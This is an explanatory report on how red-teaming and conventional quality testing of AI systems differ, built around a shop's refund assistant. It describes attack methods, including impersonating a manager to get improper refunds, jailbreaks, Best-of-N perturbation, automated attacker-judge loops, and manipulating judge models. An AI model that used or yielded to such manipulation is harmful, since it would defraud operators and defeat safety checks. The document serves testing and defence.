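# Red-teaming and standard software-quality testing for AI systems: when each is required and what each misses

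## Two ways to test an AI system

Companies test AI systems in two broad ways. In standard quality testing, testers check a system against stated requirements and metrics, such as accuracy or failure rate, when it is used as its makers expect. In red-teaming, people or programs try to make the system fail or cause harm, usually from an adversary's point of view, and base each new attempt on the system's earlier answers. Quality testing comes from software engineering, while red-teaming started in military war games and reached AI through computer security.

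Suppose an online shop accepts returns for thirty days and runs a customer-service assistant that answers questions and can issue refunds. The assistant fails in ordinary use if it tells a customer who asks about returning a coat that she has sixty days. It fails under attack if it refunds a customer who missed the deadline but claims to be a store manager checking the refund function. A tester who runs five hundred past customer questions through the assistant will probably catch a deadline that it often gets wrong, but those questions may well not include any from someone posing as a manager. A red-teamer looking for ways to get improper refunds may never ask about the deadline.

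Ordinary failures can have legal consequences. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable for a wrong claim by its customer-support chatbot, a case mentioned in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024).

### The model and the system around it

The shop's assistant is a system built around a language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce more text. The model cannot issue refunds by itself. The system also includes standing instructions, a copy of the returns policy, a connection to the order records, and ordinary code that sends money when the model outputs a refund request. It may also require an employee to approve payments above a set limit.

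Testing only the model can make a system look safer or less safe than it is. If customers can persuade the model to approve late claims, they do little harm as long as the payment code checks the order date and refuses those claims. But if customers can edit the order date on the shop's website, even a model that resists every trick offers no protection. *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025), an outline from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, similarly warns that an organization that tests only its model's security has not measured its system's security, because it has left out the infrastructure. The outline also notes that knowledge is split along the supply chain. The model's developer understands it well but rarely sees how resellers and customers use it, while the shop knows its customers but has little insight into the model.

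People who come to AI from computer security tend to argue strongly that red teams should look beyond the model to the whole system. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) argues that AI red teams would test more thoroughly if they also considered a system's non-AI components. In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) complain that current practice concentrates on flaws in models. They propose separate red-teaming of the whole system, starting before anyone builds it by asking whether the problem needs AI at all.

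### Varying answers and missing specifications

The shop's payment code does the same thing whenever it gets the same order, but the model may respond differently to the same input. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word, and the software running it usually picks one at random according to those probabilities, then repeats the process. The same question can therefore get a right answer on Monday and a wrong one on Tuesday, even though nobody has changed anything.

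Operators can turn the randomness down, but customers will still phrase the same question in countless ways. Turri, Dzombak and colleagues note in *Measuring AI Systems Beyond Accuracy* (2022) that an AI system may behave as expected on one input and go wrong on a similar one, which limits how much any set of tests can cover. Rushby described the same problem in a 1988 report for NASA, *Quality Measures and Assurance for AI Software*, which dealt with expert systems, programs that reason from a store of written rules and facts. Very similar inputs could produce wildly different outputs, so he considered it very risky to extrapolate from test cases.

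Many test results are therefore rates. If the assistant misstates the deadline in one conversation out of a hundred, a test of ten independent conversations will show no error about nine times in ten.

The other difficulty is knowing what counts as correct behavior. The programmer who writes the refund code can specify in advance exactly what it must do, but nobody writes such a specification for the model, whose behavior comes from its training data. The shop can require the model to give the correct deadline, but it cannot list every acceptable reply to an angry customer. Rushby wrote that requirements and specifications for AI software generally did not exist, so failures could go unnoticed because users did not know what the correct behavior would be.

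His remedy was to divide requirements into two kinds. "Service" requirements cover matters such as input formats and processing speed, and developers should state them as rigorously as for any other software. "Competency" requirements compare the system with human skill and may have to stay vague. For the shop, replying within three seconds is a service requirement, and handling a complaint as well as an experienced clerk is a competency requirement. The division is still useful, partly because a designer can move a requirement from one kind to the other. Once the payment code checks the order date, "no late refunds" no longer depends on the model's judgment, and a tester can verify it like any other program rule.

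### TEVV

The usual term for these checks is TEVV, which stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. Its purpose is to establish whether developers have built a system correctly and whether it is fit for its job. NIST's outline treats evaluation as the broadest of the four, covering any use of a documented method to determine how far something meets a set of criteria. Verification compares a system with its specification, and validation compares it with the needs of its intended use. The shop's assistant could pass verification because it applies the thirty-day return rule in the shop's order, but fail validation because the order left out the shop's policy of letting customers return Christmas presents until the end of January.

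NIST uses "testing" to mean one of many methods of evaluation, a strictly specified and repeatable procedure for measuring a defined characteristic. Scoring the assistant on a fixed list of questions fits that description. An improvised attack, in which each message depends on the last reply, fits it poorly and seems closer to another form of evaluation, although people call both testing in everyday speech.

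The vocabulary is unsettled. NIST says that some common uses of "red teaming" in AI conflict with uses elsewhere in AI and in other fields. At the end of July 2026, NIST still listed its proposed standard for testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) as a draft outline. In August it published a separate draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), which describes a four-stage method for designing assessments, and asked the public to comment on the definitions of the four TEVV terms.

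### Quality assurance, from software to AI

In October 1968, around fifty computing experts met for four days in Garmisch, southern Germany, at a NATO-sponsored conference on how to produce reliable software (The Register, *Cold War comfort on software engineering’s birthday*, 2008). The organizers called it a conference on "software engineering", which was then a deliberately provocative name because it implied that programmers ought to work with the discipline of engineers.

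*The growth of software testing* (Gelperin and Hetzel, 1988) divides the history of testing into periods. Until 1956, hardly anyone distinguished testing from debugging. From 1957 to 1978, testers aimed to show that a program met its requirements, and from 1979 they aimed to find errors. So quality testers were trying to make programs fail long before anyone red-teamed a chatbot. But a quality tester looks for mistakes that matter in expected use, while a red-teamer plays someone who wants the system to fail.

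By the 1980s, software quality assurance had standards, independent verification teams and a mathematical theory of reliability. Engineers defined reliability as the probability that a program runs without failure for a given time under given circumstances, which they called the operational profile. For the shop's assistant, the profile is the mix of messages that customers ordinarily send. A program's reliability can change with its profile. In an illustrative example from Rushby, a text editor has a reliability of 0.97 over eight hours when a secretary uses it and 0.83 when a hacker does. For the same reason, the assistant's failure rate with polite customers can't be used as an estimate of its failure rate with fraudsters.

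Rushby was already applying this apparatus to AI, with cockpit aids for airliners in mind. He found little practice to build on and cited Green and Keyes on a vicious circle in which customers did not require verification of expert systems because nobody knew how to do it, and nobody learned how because customers did not require it. Performance measurement was more established. NIST has long evaluated AI in speech, computer vision, biometrics and robotics, mostly by how well the technology performs. Turri and colleagues observed in 2022 that most machine-learning projects still focused on accuracy at the expense of qualities such as robustness. Shared methods have developed slowly, even for automated tests of language models. When NIST sought comments on its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* in early 2026, it described consistent evaluation practices as "only beginning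 to emerge".

### Red teams, from war games to chatbots

Majumdar and colleagues trace red-teaming to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which blue pieces stood for Prussian forces and red pieces for the enemy. Other writers trace the color to the Cold War, when American planners used red for the Soviet Union. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) dates the US military's formal use of "red team" to as early as the 1960s. Both accounts of the color could be true if the Americans inherited it from the Prussian game, but it is unclear from these histories whether they did.

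Computer security took up the practice in the same decade. Time-sharing had let many people use one computer at once from separate terminals, so one user's program now sat in memory beside another's secrets. In 1967 Bernard Peters of the National Security Agency (NSA) told a computer conference that programs "must be considered to be hostile". *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust* (MacKenzie and Pottinger, 1997) describes how the Rand Corporation, a research organization with close ties to the military, tried to break into early time-sharing systems for the government. It also describes a 1972 report by an Air Force panel under James Anderson, which said that "tiger teams" had succeeded every time they tried to get around the security controls of existing systems.

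The panel proposed an $8 million research program to design security into a small core of the software, rather than more frequent attacks followed by repairs. It judged that patching the flaws found this way would be difficult, expensive and probably futile. The Air Force had learned from successful attacks that its systems were insecure, but not how to build a secure one.

According to Majumdar and colleagues, in the 1980s the NSA set up red teams to assess classified systems. In June 1997 the agency played the attacker in Eligible Receiver, a Defense Department exercise that included mock cyberattacks. A security red team at Sandia, an American national laboratory, used only publicly available attacks and announced them in advance, but still broke in. One member, David Duggan, said in Sandia's *Keep telling yourself* that the team looked for uses of a system "other than the way they were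 intended". That description fits the false store manager well, because he attacks the assistant by talking to it, which is how customers are meant to use it.

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) recommended red-team exercises for AI systems and asked what skills a person would need to undermine one. According to Majumdar and colleagues, few AI developers knew the term "red-teaming" before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. It then spread within months. OpenAI brought in more than fifty outside experts to probe its GPT-4 model before releasing it in March 2023. That August, at the hacker conference DEF CON, over two thousand volunteers tried to make large language models misbehave. According to CSET, a technology-policy center at Georgetown University, their tasks included getting a model to confidently give a wrong answer to a math problem and to reveal a fake credit card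 number. CSET cautioned that this kind of prompting was closer to stress testing than to the red-teaming security professionals do, and that any red-teaming should be only one phase of a broader process.

In October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order that required developers to share red-team results for models that posed serious risks to security or public health. President Trump rescinded it in January 2025.

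### High-stakes and high-risk

The shop's owner needs to know what each method can show about the assistant and what each would miss. Lawmakers need to know this too, because they decide who has to do which kind of testing. Red teams are expensive, as Gillespie and colleagues point out, and smaller companies may have to hire outside firms. One response is to reserve red-teaming for high-stakes systems, but that requires deciding which systems those are.

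"High-stakes" describes a system whose failure could do severe, widespread or irreversible harm. "High-risk" is a legal category in the European Union's AI Act of 2024, which assigns it mainly according to how a system is used. Sorting job applications is a high-risk use, so a program that ranks applicants for a ten-person bakery would normally be high-risk in law, although its mistakes would affect few people. A general-purpose model that could help an intruder shut down hospital computers is high-stakes, but the Act handles general-purpose models under separate rules. The shop's assistant is probably neither, because answering questions about coats is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses and most of its failures would cost someone money that the shop could repay or absorb.

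## What standard quality testing measures

Testers need a definition of quality before they can measure it. For software in general, the usual reference is *Product quality model* (2023), a joint standard from the international bodies ISO and IEC that is better known by its number, 25010. It divides quality into nine characteristics, and each of those into narrower ones that a buyer or developer can turn into requirements. Users of the standard set the required values themselves. A shop, for example, has to decide how quickly its AI assistant must answer and how many wrong answers are tolerable.

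### Nine characteristics of quality

The table applies the nine characteristics to the shop's assistant. The last column lists what a companion standard, ISO/IEC 25059, adds or changes for AI.

| Characteristic | For the shop's assistant | Added or changed for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Functional suitability | It gives the correct deadline and can do what customers need | Functional adaptability; a new note on correctness |
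| Performance efficiency | It answers fast enough at a reasonable computing cost | Environmental sustainability (draft edition only) |
| Compatibility | It exchanges data correctly with the order records | |
| Interaction capability | Customers can follow it and can reach a clerk | User controllability, transparency |
| Reliability | It keeps working through the December rush | Robustness |
| Security | It shows customers only their own orders and withstands attacks | Intervenability (an operator can step in to prevent harm) |
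| Maintainability | Staff can update the returns policy without breaking anything else | |
| Flexibility | The shop can switch to another model | |
| Safety | It never advises mixing two cleaning products that give off toxic gas | |

The current edition of 25059 dates from 2023, and Europe adopted it unchanged the next year as ISO/IEC's *Quality model for AI systems* (2024). The European standards body CEN has circulated a draft of the second edition as *Quality models for AI systems* (2025), and voting closed in March 2026. arc42's *ISO/IEC 25059*, a short online summary, already lists a final draft.

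For ordinary software, functional correctness means giving accurate results. ISO and IEC kept this characteristic for AI systems but noted that they, especially those with learned models, "do not usually provide functional correctness in all observed circumstances". A sensible requirement for the assistant therefore sets a tolerable rate of wrong answers. Robustness is much harder to verify, because the draft defines it as the degree to which a system stays correct "under any circumstances", which no finite set of tests can cover.

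Quality testing and red-teaming overlap because security is on the list. Security includes confidentiality and, since 2023, resistance, the ability to keep operating under attack. A quality tester can log in as one customer, ask for another customer's order and confirm that the assistant refuses. A red-teamer would keep trying after the refusal. ISO and IEC are also preparing *Quality assessment of prompt-based text-to-text systems that utilize generative AI*, which includes red-teaming among the methods of assessing quality.

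### From unit tests to monitoring

According to ISO/IEC's *Overview of testing AI systems* (2025), testers should start from a list of risks, ranked by likelihood and severity, and choose tests to address them. They then usually work upward from small parts to the whole. Ordinary software goes through unit, integration, system and acceptance testing. For AI, the overview adds data testing and model testing between the unit and integration stages.

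A unit test runs one piece of code by itself. For the payment code, a tester enters an order that is thirty days old and expects a refund, then one that is thirty-one days old and expects a refusal. Unit tests work as well for this code as they always have. *Rethinking Testing for LLM Applications* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2025) divides applications built on large language models (LLMs) into three layers. The outer layer is ordinary code, and established tests apply to it directly. The middle layer assembles the model's input from instructions, messages and documents, and testers have to adapt their methods to it. The third layer is the model itself, which needs statistical evaluation.

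Quality testing also covers the data. A shop that trained its own model would check that its training examples were accurate and typical of its customers. A shop that rents a model usually can't inspect the training data, so it can only check its own material, for example by confirming that the assistant has the current returns policy.

Model testing often begins with a held-out test, which scores the model on examples that nobody used to build it. The shop might set aside 500 past questions with answers approved by its clerks. Developers must not consult these while they rewrite the assistant's instructions, or the score will partly measure how well the instructions fit the test. The overall score also does not show how accurate the assistant is on each topic. If it gets 470 questions right, it scores 94%, but it could still have missed 15 of the 40 questions about the deadline, which would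 make it only 62.5% accurate on those.

Integration tests check whether the parts work together. The order records might store April 3 as 04/03, which the model reads as March 4, so the assistant tells a customer that her thirty days are up. The records and the model could each have passed their own tests. Ma and colleagues point out that many faults arise as data passes between layers. According to NIST, testing by parts is harder for AI in general because a model's unpredictable behavior makes it difficult to work out how the model will affect everything built on it.

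System tests run whole conversations through the finished assistant. The assistant may tell a customer that it has refunded her when it has sent no money or sent it twice. Testers can't detect these errors from the reply alone, so they also have to check the payment record. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) calls for testing the trajectory as well, which is the full record of the model's reasoning, its calls to other software and the results that came back. The paper is about agents, systems in which a model takes actions through other software, as the shop's assistant does when it issues refunds. Developers already have tools that record trajectories, but they rarely turn the findings into automated tests. In acceptance testing, the last stage before release, the shop's clerks could try the assistant and judge whether it is fit to answer customers.

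A regression test is a stored test that developers rerun after every change. When the shop finds that the assistant has promised someone sixty days, it fixes the fault and keeps the question as a test. It reruns its stored questions because a new sentence in the instructions, or a new version of the supplier's model, can change answers that nobody meant to change. Random variation makes the results harder to interpret. Suppose the shop has 100 stored questions and the assistant gets each one right 99% of the time. All 100 will pass in only about 37% of runs (0.99 to the power of 100), so most runs will include a failure even when nothing has changed. One remedy is to repeat or reword each question and set a required pass rate. Ma and colleagues give the example of rewording a programming request 100 ways and requiring at least 95% of the resulting programs to work.

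Load tests show how the system performs under heavy traffic. The tester might simulate the first working day after Christmas, with 300 customers writing at once, and measure how long they wait. An average can hide a few very long waits, so testers often report the 95th percentile, the time within which 95% of replies arrive. Heavy traffic can also expose faults other than slow replies. If the payment service responds too slowly, the assistant may treat its request as failed and send a second refund.

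Testing continues after release, because customers and products change. If the shop starts selling furniture, customers will ask about collection, which none of the 500 held-out questions covered. ISO and IEC call such a change concept drift when it makes a model perform worse, and they consider it essential to repeat the original model tests periodically. Ordinary monitoring software detects crashes and slow replies, but not a wrong answer about the deadline. To catch that, someone has to read a sample of real conversations or watch for indirect signs, such as a rise in disputed refunds.

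### Metrics that carry over to a learned model

One well-established metric of software quality is defect density, the number of known defects per thousand lines of code. If the payment code has 4,000 lines and six known defects, its defect density is 1.5. The metric has no obvious equivalent for a language model. The model consists of billions of numbers set by training, and when it gives the wrong deadline, nobody can point to the number at fault.

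Code coverage is the share of a program's code that the tests have run at least once. It is still useful for the payment code, but testers can learn almost nothing about the model from it, because the software that runs a language model performs much the same operations whatever the customer asks. A single question can therefore cover nearly all of that software.

Of the standard software measures, failure rate, the share of conversations or operating hours in which the system fails, applies best to AI systems. For the assistant, the rate is useful only if the test conversations resemble the operational profile and testers agree on what counts as a failure. A clumsy apology and a wrongly refused refund also count equally unless the shop records them separately.

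Mean time between failures is the operating time divided by the number of failures. It suits outages, but the number of wrong answers depends on how many questions customers ask. If the assistant handles 2,000 conversations a day and fails in one of every hundred, it fails twenty times a day, or once every 72 minutes on average. If traffic doubles in December, the average falls to 36 minutes even though the assistant is as accurate as before. Failures per conversation are therefore a better measure for a chatbot.

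Standard measures for AI are still changing. In 2024, ISO and IEC published a specification for measuring the characteristics in 25059, and a working group has already drafted a replacement for that specification, *Measurement and guidance for quality evaluation of AI systems*.

### The test oracle problem

To count failures, a tester needs a test oracle, a way to decide whether an output is right. For the payment code, the thirty-day rule is enough. For the held-out questions, the shop has its clerks' answers, but a program that looks for an exact match will reject good replies that are worded differently. Huo and colleagues add that whether an answer is acceptable can depend on who is asking.

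An easy alternative is to record what the system does today and treat any later change as an error. Some automatic test generators, such as EvoSuite, do this, which means treating the current code as correct. If the assistant now wrongly promises sixty days, the recorded test will fail when someone fixes it. Language models that write tests also tend to treat the current code as correct. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) cites a study in which generating tests from faulty code reduced the share of faults the tests detected from 25% to about 14%.

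In metamorphic testing, the tester states how the outputs for two related inputs should compare and looks for violations, so they don't need to know the correct output for either input. For example, someone can test a sine function by checking that it gives the same value for 1.3 and π − 1.3, without knowing the sine of 1.3.

Suppose the shop lets its assistant offer vouchers of up to $20 to customers whose parcels arrive late. No rule sets the amount, and two experienced clerks might choose differently. A metamorphic test could go as follows:

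1. The tester writes a first input, in which a customer complains politely that her $60 order came four days late.
2. The tester states a relation: if the delay grows and nothing else changes, the voucher must not shrink. If v(d) is the average voucher for a delay of d days, then v(10) must be at least v(4).
3. The tester makes a second input by changing the delay from four days to ten, both in the complaint and in the delivery record.
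4. The tester runs each input fifty times, because the offers vary. The average comes to $8.10 for four days and $6.90 for ten.
5. The tester checks whether chance could explain the difference. If single offers have a standard deviation of $2, each average has a standard error of 2/√50, or about $0.28, and the difference between the averages has one of about $0.40. The gap of $1.20 is three times that, so the tester reports a fault.

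The tester has found this fault without knowing the right voucher for either delay, but can't tell which of the two averages is wrong. The relation is also easy to satisfy by accident, since an assistant that offered every customer nothing would pass, as would one that always offered $20. Testers therefore combine several relations with ordinary limits on the total cost. Another relation might be that changing the customer's name should leave the average offer unchanged.

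Finding good relations takes thought, and researchers have begun to use language models for it. *Large Language Models for Software Testing* (2025) reviews 26 articles on using these models to address the oracle problem. Of the 20 that propose a method, some use the model to derive metamorphic relations. Someone still needs to check the relations, because tests based on a false one will report faults that don't exist.

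Behavioral checklists are another answer. *Beyond Accuracy: Behavioral Testing of NLP Models with CheckList* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced the best-known one, when most language software did single jobs such as deciding whether a review was favorable. CheckList has testers list the abilities a task requires, such as handling negation, and write up to three kinds of test for each. The first kind uses simple cases with known answers. The second and third are metamorphic tests, which change the input and check how the output responds. The second makes changes that should not affect the output, such as swapping one person's name for another. The third makes changes that should push the output in a known direction, so adding "I hated it" to a review should not make its score more favorable.

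In one user study, people who used CheckList wrote twice as many tests and found almost three times as many bugs as those who didn't. In another, a team used it to find new bugs in a commercial product that the team had already tested extensively. Maiorano (2026), in *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate*, considers CheckList well suited to isolated tasks but argues that testers of today's applications must evaluate the whole conversation, including document searches and calls to other software. The shop could still use CheckList's approach by listing abilities such as "applies the Christmas exception" and testing each over several turns.

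Many developers now use a second language model to grade the answers. This is cheap and handles varied wording, but Ma and colleagues warn that the grader may be inconsistent or biased and needs monitoring. It can also assess only what it is given. Maiorano compared a model's verdicts with those of an automated release check on a sample of 60 cases and found little more agreement than expected by chance (a kappa of 0.13, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). He attributes the disagreements to slow replies and messages sent to the wrong component, which don't show in the text of an answer. The model did flag poor content that the automated check had missed.

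### Coverage is a weak guide

Even with a good oracle, testers need to know when they have tested enough. Many software teams set a target for code coverage, but this can mislead. In the payment code, a test with a ten-day-old order and another with a forty-five-day-old order together run both the branch that pays and the branch that refuses, so coverage is complete. If a programmer accidentally changes "thirty days or fewer" to "fewer than thirty days", both tests still pass, and the shop turns away customers on day thirty.

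In *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness* (2014), Inozemtseva and Holmes tested whether test suites that cover more code catch more faults. They generated 31,000 suites for five Java programs, the largest of which had 724,000 lines of code. They measured how much code each suite covered, then planted small artificial faults and counted how many each suite caught. Among suites with the same number of tests, coverage had only a low to moderate correlation with the share of faults caught, and stricter kinds of coverage predicted that share no better. They concluded that coverage helps to locate untested code but is a poor target for test quality.

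In *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* (2020), Chen, Gopinath, Holmes and colleagues argued that researchers should not hold the number of tests fixed, as the 2014 comparison did. Developers normally raise coverage by adding tests, so comparing sets of equal size doesn't show what they would gain. That makes the 2014 result weaker evidence against pursuing coverage, but high coverage still doesn't prove that tests are good. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* points out that a test with the wrong expectation can cover faulty code and pass.

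Researchers also tried to build an equivalent for neural networks, the kind of program behind modern language models. Neuron coverage is the share of a network's units that the test inputs activate, and they hoped that activating more units would expose more faults. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues tested this in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020). They altered existing programs for generating misleading inputs so that the programs were also designed to raise neuron coverage. The resulting tests found fewer defects, looked less natural and led the networks to give a narrower range of answers. This is stronger evidence against a coverage target than the Java study provides, because pursuing the target made the tests worse.

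More recent proposals base coverage on what users ask and what systems do. Ma and colleagues suggest grouping inputs by meaning and testing every group. For the shop, one group might be questions about presents and another complaints about damage. Huo and colleagues suggest measuring which tools an agent uses and which sequences of steps it takes. These measures fit the assistant better than neuron coverage does, but a tester can cover every group with one easy question each and miss all the hard ones. Huo and colleagues report that there is still no widely accepted standard for how much agent testing is enough, so developers rely on their own judgment in each project.

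### Deciding whether to release

Maiorano gives an unusually detailed account of how a developer turns all this into a decision. He tested a marketing assistant 38 times over more than 20 internal releases. The set of test scenarios grew from 59 to 133 and included adversarial messages as well as ordinary requests. To be released automatically, a version had to meet five thresholds:

- It completed at least 80% of tasks without a detected problem.
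- It kept track of the earlier conversation in at least 90% of the research tests that required it.
- Its 95th-percentile response time was under 15 seconds.
- It passed at least 95% of safety tests, which included attempts to override its instructions.
- It cited evidence in at least 80% of answers that depended on retrieved information.

Engineers reviewed any version that narrowly missed a threshold. If any score fell below 70% of its threshold, the system rejected the version outright. This happened twice, and both times missing citations revealed the fault. Without the citation measure, the system would have released both versions. A single overall accuracy score could easily have missed the faults too, which is a good reason to measure several things. But the citation measure only checks whether an answer cites evidence, so an assistant could pass while citing sources that don't support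 what it says.

The safety threshold is also looser than Maiorano's description of it as "near-zero tolerance" suggests. A version that failed one safety test in twenty would pass, and the system would reject a version outright only if it failed more than a third of them. That might be acceptable for an assistant that writes marketing reports, but the shop should not accept it for refunds unless the payment code also blocks improper refunds. Maiorano set the thresholds from the same product's earlier performance, so other developers can use the method but shouldn't copy the numbers.

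Few projects seem to test agents this broadly. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (2026) examined agents' code repositories and found mostly conventional regression tests. Tests for agents that overstep their permissions or follow instructions hidden in untrusted documents were much less systematic. Some projects store known attacks as ordinary tests. One checks that its software rejects file paths containing characters an attacker could use to reach forbidden files. Huo and colleagues cite a study of open-source agents in which only about 7–8% of tests covered anything beyond basic function, such as security, speed or recovery from faults, and most of those covered security.

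## What red-teaming is and how it is done

Red-teamers look for new attacks, while rerunning stored attacks shows whether known ones still work. President Biden's 2023 executive order described red-teaming as structured testing for weaknesses, usually done by dedicated teams using adversarial methods.

Red-teaming includes a good deal of work before and after the attacks. The *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026), from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance, describes eight phases, from planning and reconnaissance, through breaking in and assessing the damage, to reporting and repair.

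### Planning an exercise

The team starts with a threat model, which states who might attack, what access and skill they have, and what they want. One threat model for the shop's assistant is a customer with no technical skill who wants a refund after the deadline and can only type into the chat window. Another is a former employee who knows how the order records work. In *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) suggest asking "risks of what, to whom, posed by whom or what?" for each area of testing.

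AI red teams often skip this step, according to *From Firewalls to Frontiers*. Many work on jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to break its safety rules, without considering whether an attacker could get the same material from a web search.

The team and the system's owner then agree on rules of engagement, which cover the parts of the system the team may attack, the methods that are off limits, who will hear about the findings and when the testers may publish them. The rules should also protect testers who act in good faith from legal action. The shop might offer a copy of its assistant connected to invented orders, and forbid attacks on the payment provider, which belongs to another company.

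The version of the system a red team can access affects what the team can find. Ahmad and colleagues describe a range from early models without safeguards to released products. Testing an early model shows what the safeguards will have to prevent, but some findings will be obsolete by the time the product is finished. A released product has all its defenses in place, including monitoring and account bans, but the public is already using it.

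The choice of testers depends on the threat model. For its GPT-4 language model, OpenAI gave priority to expertise in natural sciences, cybersecurity and autonomous behavior. For DALL-E 3, which makes images, it gave more weight to experience with misinformation and bias. The shop would benefit from a tester who has investigated refund fraud. Employees can start early and see confidential material, while outsiders bring knowledge the company lacks and have less reason to play down what they find. Either group may spend days reading disturbing content or prompting the system to produce it, so Ahmad and colleagues recommend mental health support, fair pay and informed consent.

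### From the first attempt to the retest

Suppose a tester tells the shop's assistant that he is a store manager and wants a late refund. The assistant refuses, but mentions that managers can approve exceptions through an internal form. The tester now knows that exceptions exist and can ask about the form, whereas a tester working from a fixed list would have moved on to the next question.

Some of OpenAI's findings came from this kind of exploration. Testers of an early DALL-E found they could get around its ban on sexual images by asking for innocent things that look similar, and OpenAI strengthened the defenses before release. Testers of GPT-4o, which can talk, found that it sometimes imitated the user's voice without being asked. This was hardly a successful attack, but a quality tester working from a list of requirements might not have checked for it.

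Someone then has to judge each result. This is easy if the assistant has paid a late claim, but harder if it has given a $20 voucher to a customer who threatened a bad review and the shop has no rule about threats. Ahmad and colleagues call this judgment a key challenge. When no existing policy covers an example, the company has to write one or decide that it wants the model to behave differently.

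The team also rates the severity of each failure. A trick that any customer could copy to get $500 should rank above one that requires access to the order records and yields a voucher. The report normally includes the full exchange, so that the developer can reproduce the problem, along with the type of failure, the rating and the reasons for it.

Red-teamers may need to report flaws to others besides the system's owner. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* describes researchers who found a way to extract training data from a model and told OpenAI, which fixed the flaw. Google later released models with the same flaw.

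Repairs to a model are often partial. A date check in the payment code would stop late refunds, but if the shop only warns the assistant, in its instructions, about customers who pose as managers, the next customer may claim to be an auditor. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* points out that many well-known weaknesses of AI models have no known fix, and recommends layers of protection that don't rely on a perfectly secure model. The retest should include new variations as well as the original attack.

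Successful attacks can also become regression tests. For DALL-E 3, OpenAI had GPT-4 write many more prompts like those from its testers, then used the larger set to check that the system refused or rewrote forbidden requests. Later checks then take little time and effort, but they cover only the kinds of attack the testers had already found.

### Automated red-teaming

People can write only so many messages a day. Automated red-teaming usually replaces them with two models, one that attacks the system under test (the target) and one that judges the results. Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026), in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies*, describe the arrangement. In its adaptive form, it works like this:

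1. A person sets a goal, such as getting a refund for an order more than thirty days old.
2. The attacking model writes a message.
3. The target replies.
4. The judging model decides whether the reply meets the goal.
5. If it doesn't, the attacking model writes a new message in light of the reply and the verdict. The loop ends when an attack succeeds or the budget runs out.

Other methods adapt less. Best-of-N, for example, repeatedly sends a request with different random changes to its characters, sometimes thousands of times, until the judge marks an attempt as successful.

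Srivastava and colleagues observe that recent models tend to refuse to write hostile prompts, so testers often use an older model as the attacker, but that the judge should be as capable as possible. They also doubt that scale can make up for shared blind spots. Developers have tuned safeguards mostly on English, and an attacking model trained mostly on English may neglect the languages in which those safeguards are weakest.

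### When the judging model is wrong

The judge is the part most likely to spoil the results. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports a test of judges on the output of five attack methods against four models. The researchers first had one automated judge pick out the replies it considered harmful. People then labeled 6,642 of those replies and found only 1,437 of them, about 22%, to be harmful. (The paper prints the percentages for harmful and harmless the wrong way round.)

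Next, the researchers took a balanced sample of 2,746 replies, half of them harmful, and compared the human labels with the verdicts of four other judges. On average, the judges did only slightly better than chance. One was right about only 45% of one model's replies to undisguised requests. Combining judges didn't solve the problem, because on some kinds of request they were nearly unanimous but wrong.

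These errors can change which attack looks best. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest success rate of the methods tested, but the lowest after the researchers corrected for false alarms. It made thousands of attempts, so it had many chances to produce a harmless reply that the judge wrongly marked as harmful.

The coin-flip result applies to difficult cases. The sample left out every reply that the first judge had labeled safe, including plain refusals that almost any judge would recognize, so judges are probably more accurate over a whole exercise. False alarms still matter a great deal, because the success rate is calculated from the replies that a judge flags. The human labelers also favored the attacker by counting a reply as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if its instructions would not have worked.

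Judges also miss real harm. Srivastava and colleagues cite work by Eiras and others in which changing the style of replies raised a judge's rate of missed harm by up to 0.24 on the same data. In the most extreme case, deliberate manipulation led a judge to pass every harmful reply as safe. A developer relying on such a judge could conclude that a fix had worked when it had only changed the model's tone.

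*A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several flagged replies for each goal before counting an attack as successful, and correcting success rates for false alarms. It also offers a set of 41 kinds of request on which judges are more reliable, though their average accuracy is still only 70%. Testing only what is easy to judge could also miss subtle harms. For refund tricks, the shop can check the payment record instead of asking a model to judge.

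### Attack success rate

Exercises often report an attack success rate, the share of adversarial attempts that produce the forbidden result. The rate describes a particular attacker's results, so the shop can't use it to estimate how often ordinary customers will come to harm. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows in detail that the rate is also a poor basis for comparing exercises.

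One reason is that researchers often count goals instead of attempts. If a tester pursues 100 goals and tries each 50 times, a goal may count as achieved when any of the 50 attempts works. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a study that reported a success rate of 89% for one attack and 31% for another. The first attack generated 392 replies to each request and used the most promising one, while the second generated only one reply. If one attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 392 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%. The higher rate is therefore weak evidence that the first attack works better, since extra attempts alone could produce it.

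Chouldechova and colleagues then tried simply repeating plain requests. They sent 160 requests to a model called Llama 2 7B, fifty times each, with the randomness of its replies turned up. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply counted as a successful attack. In an earlier study, the best of 17 specialized attacks on the same model had a success rate of 88%. The two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't exactly comparable, but much of the specialized attacks' apparent effectiveness may have come from repetition.

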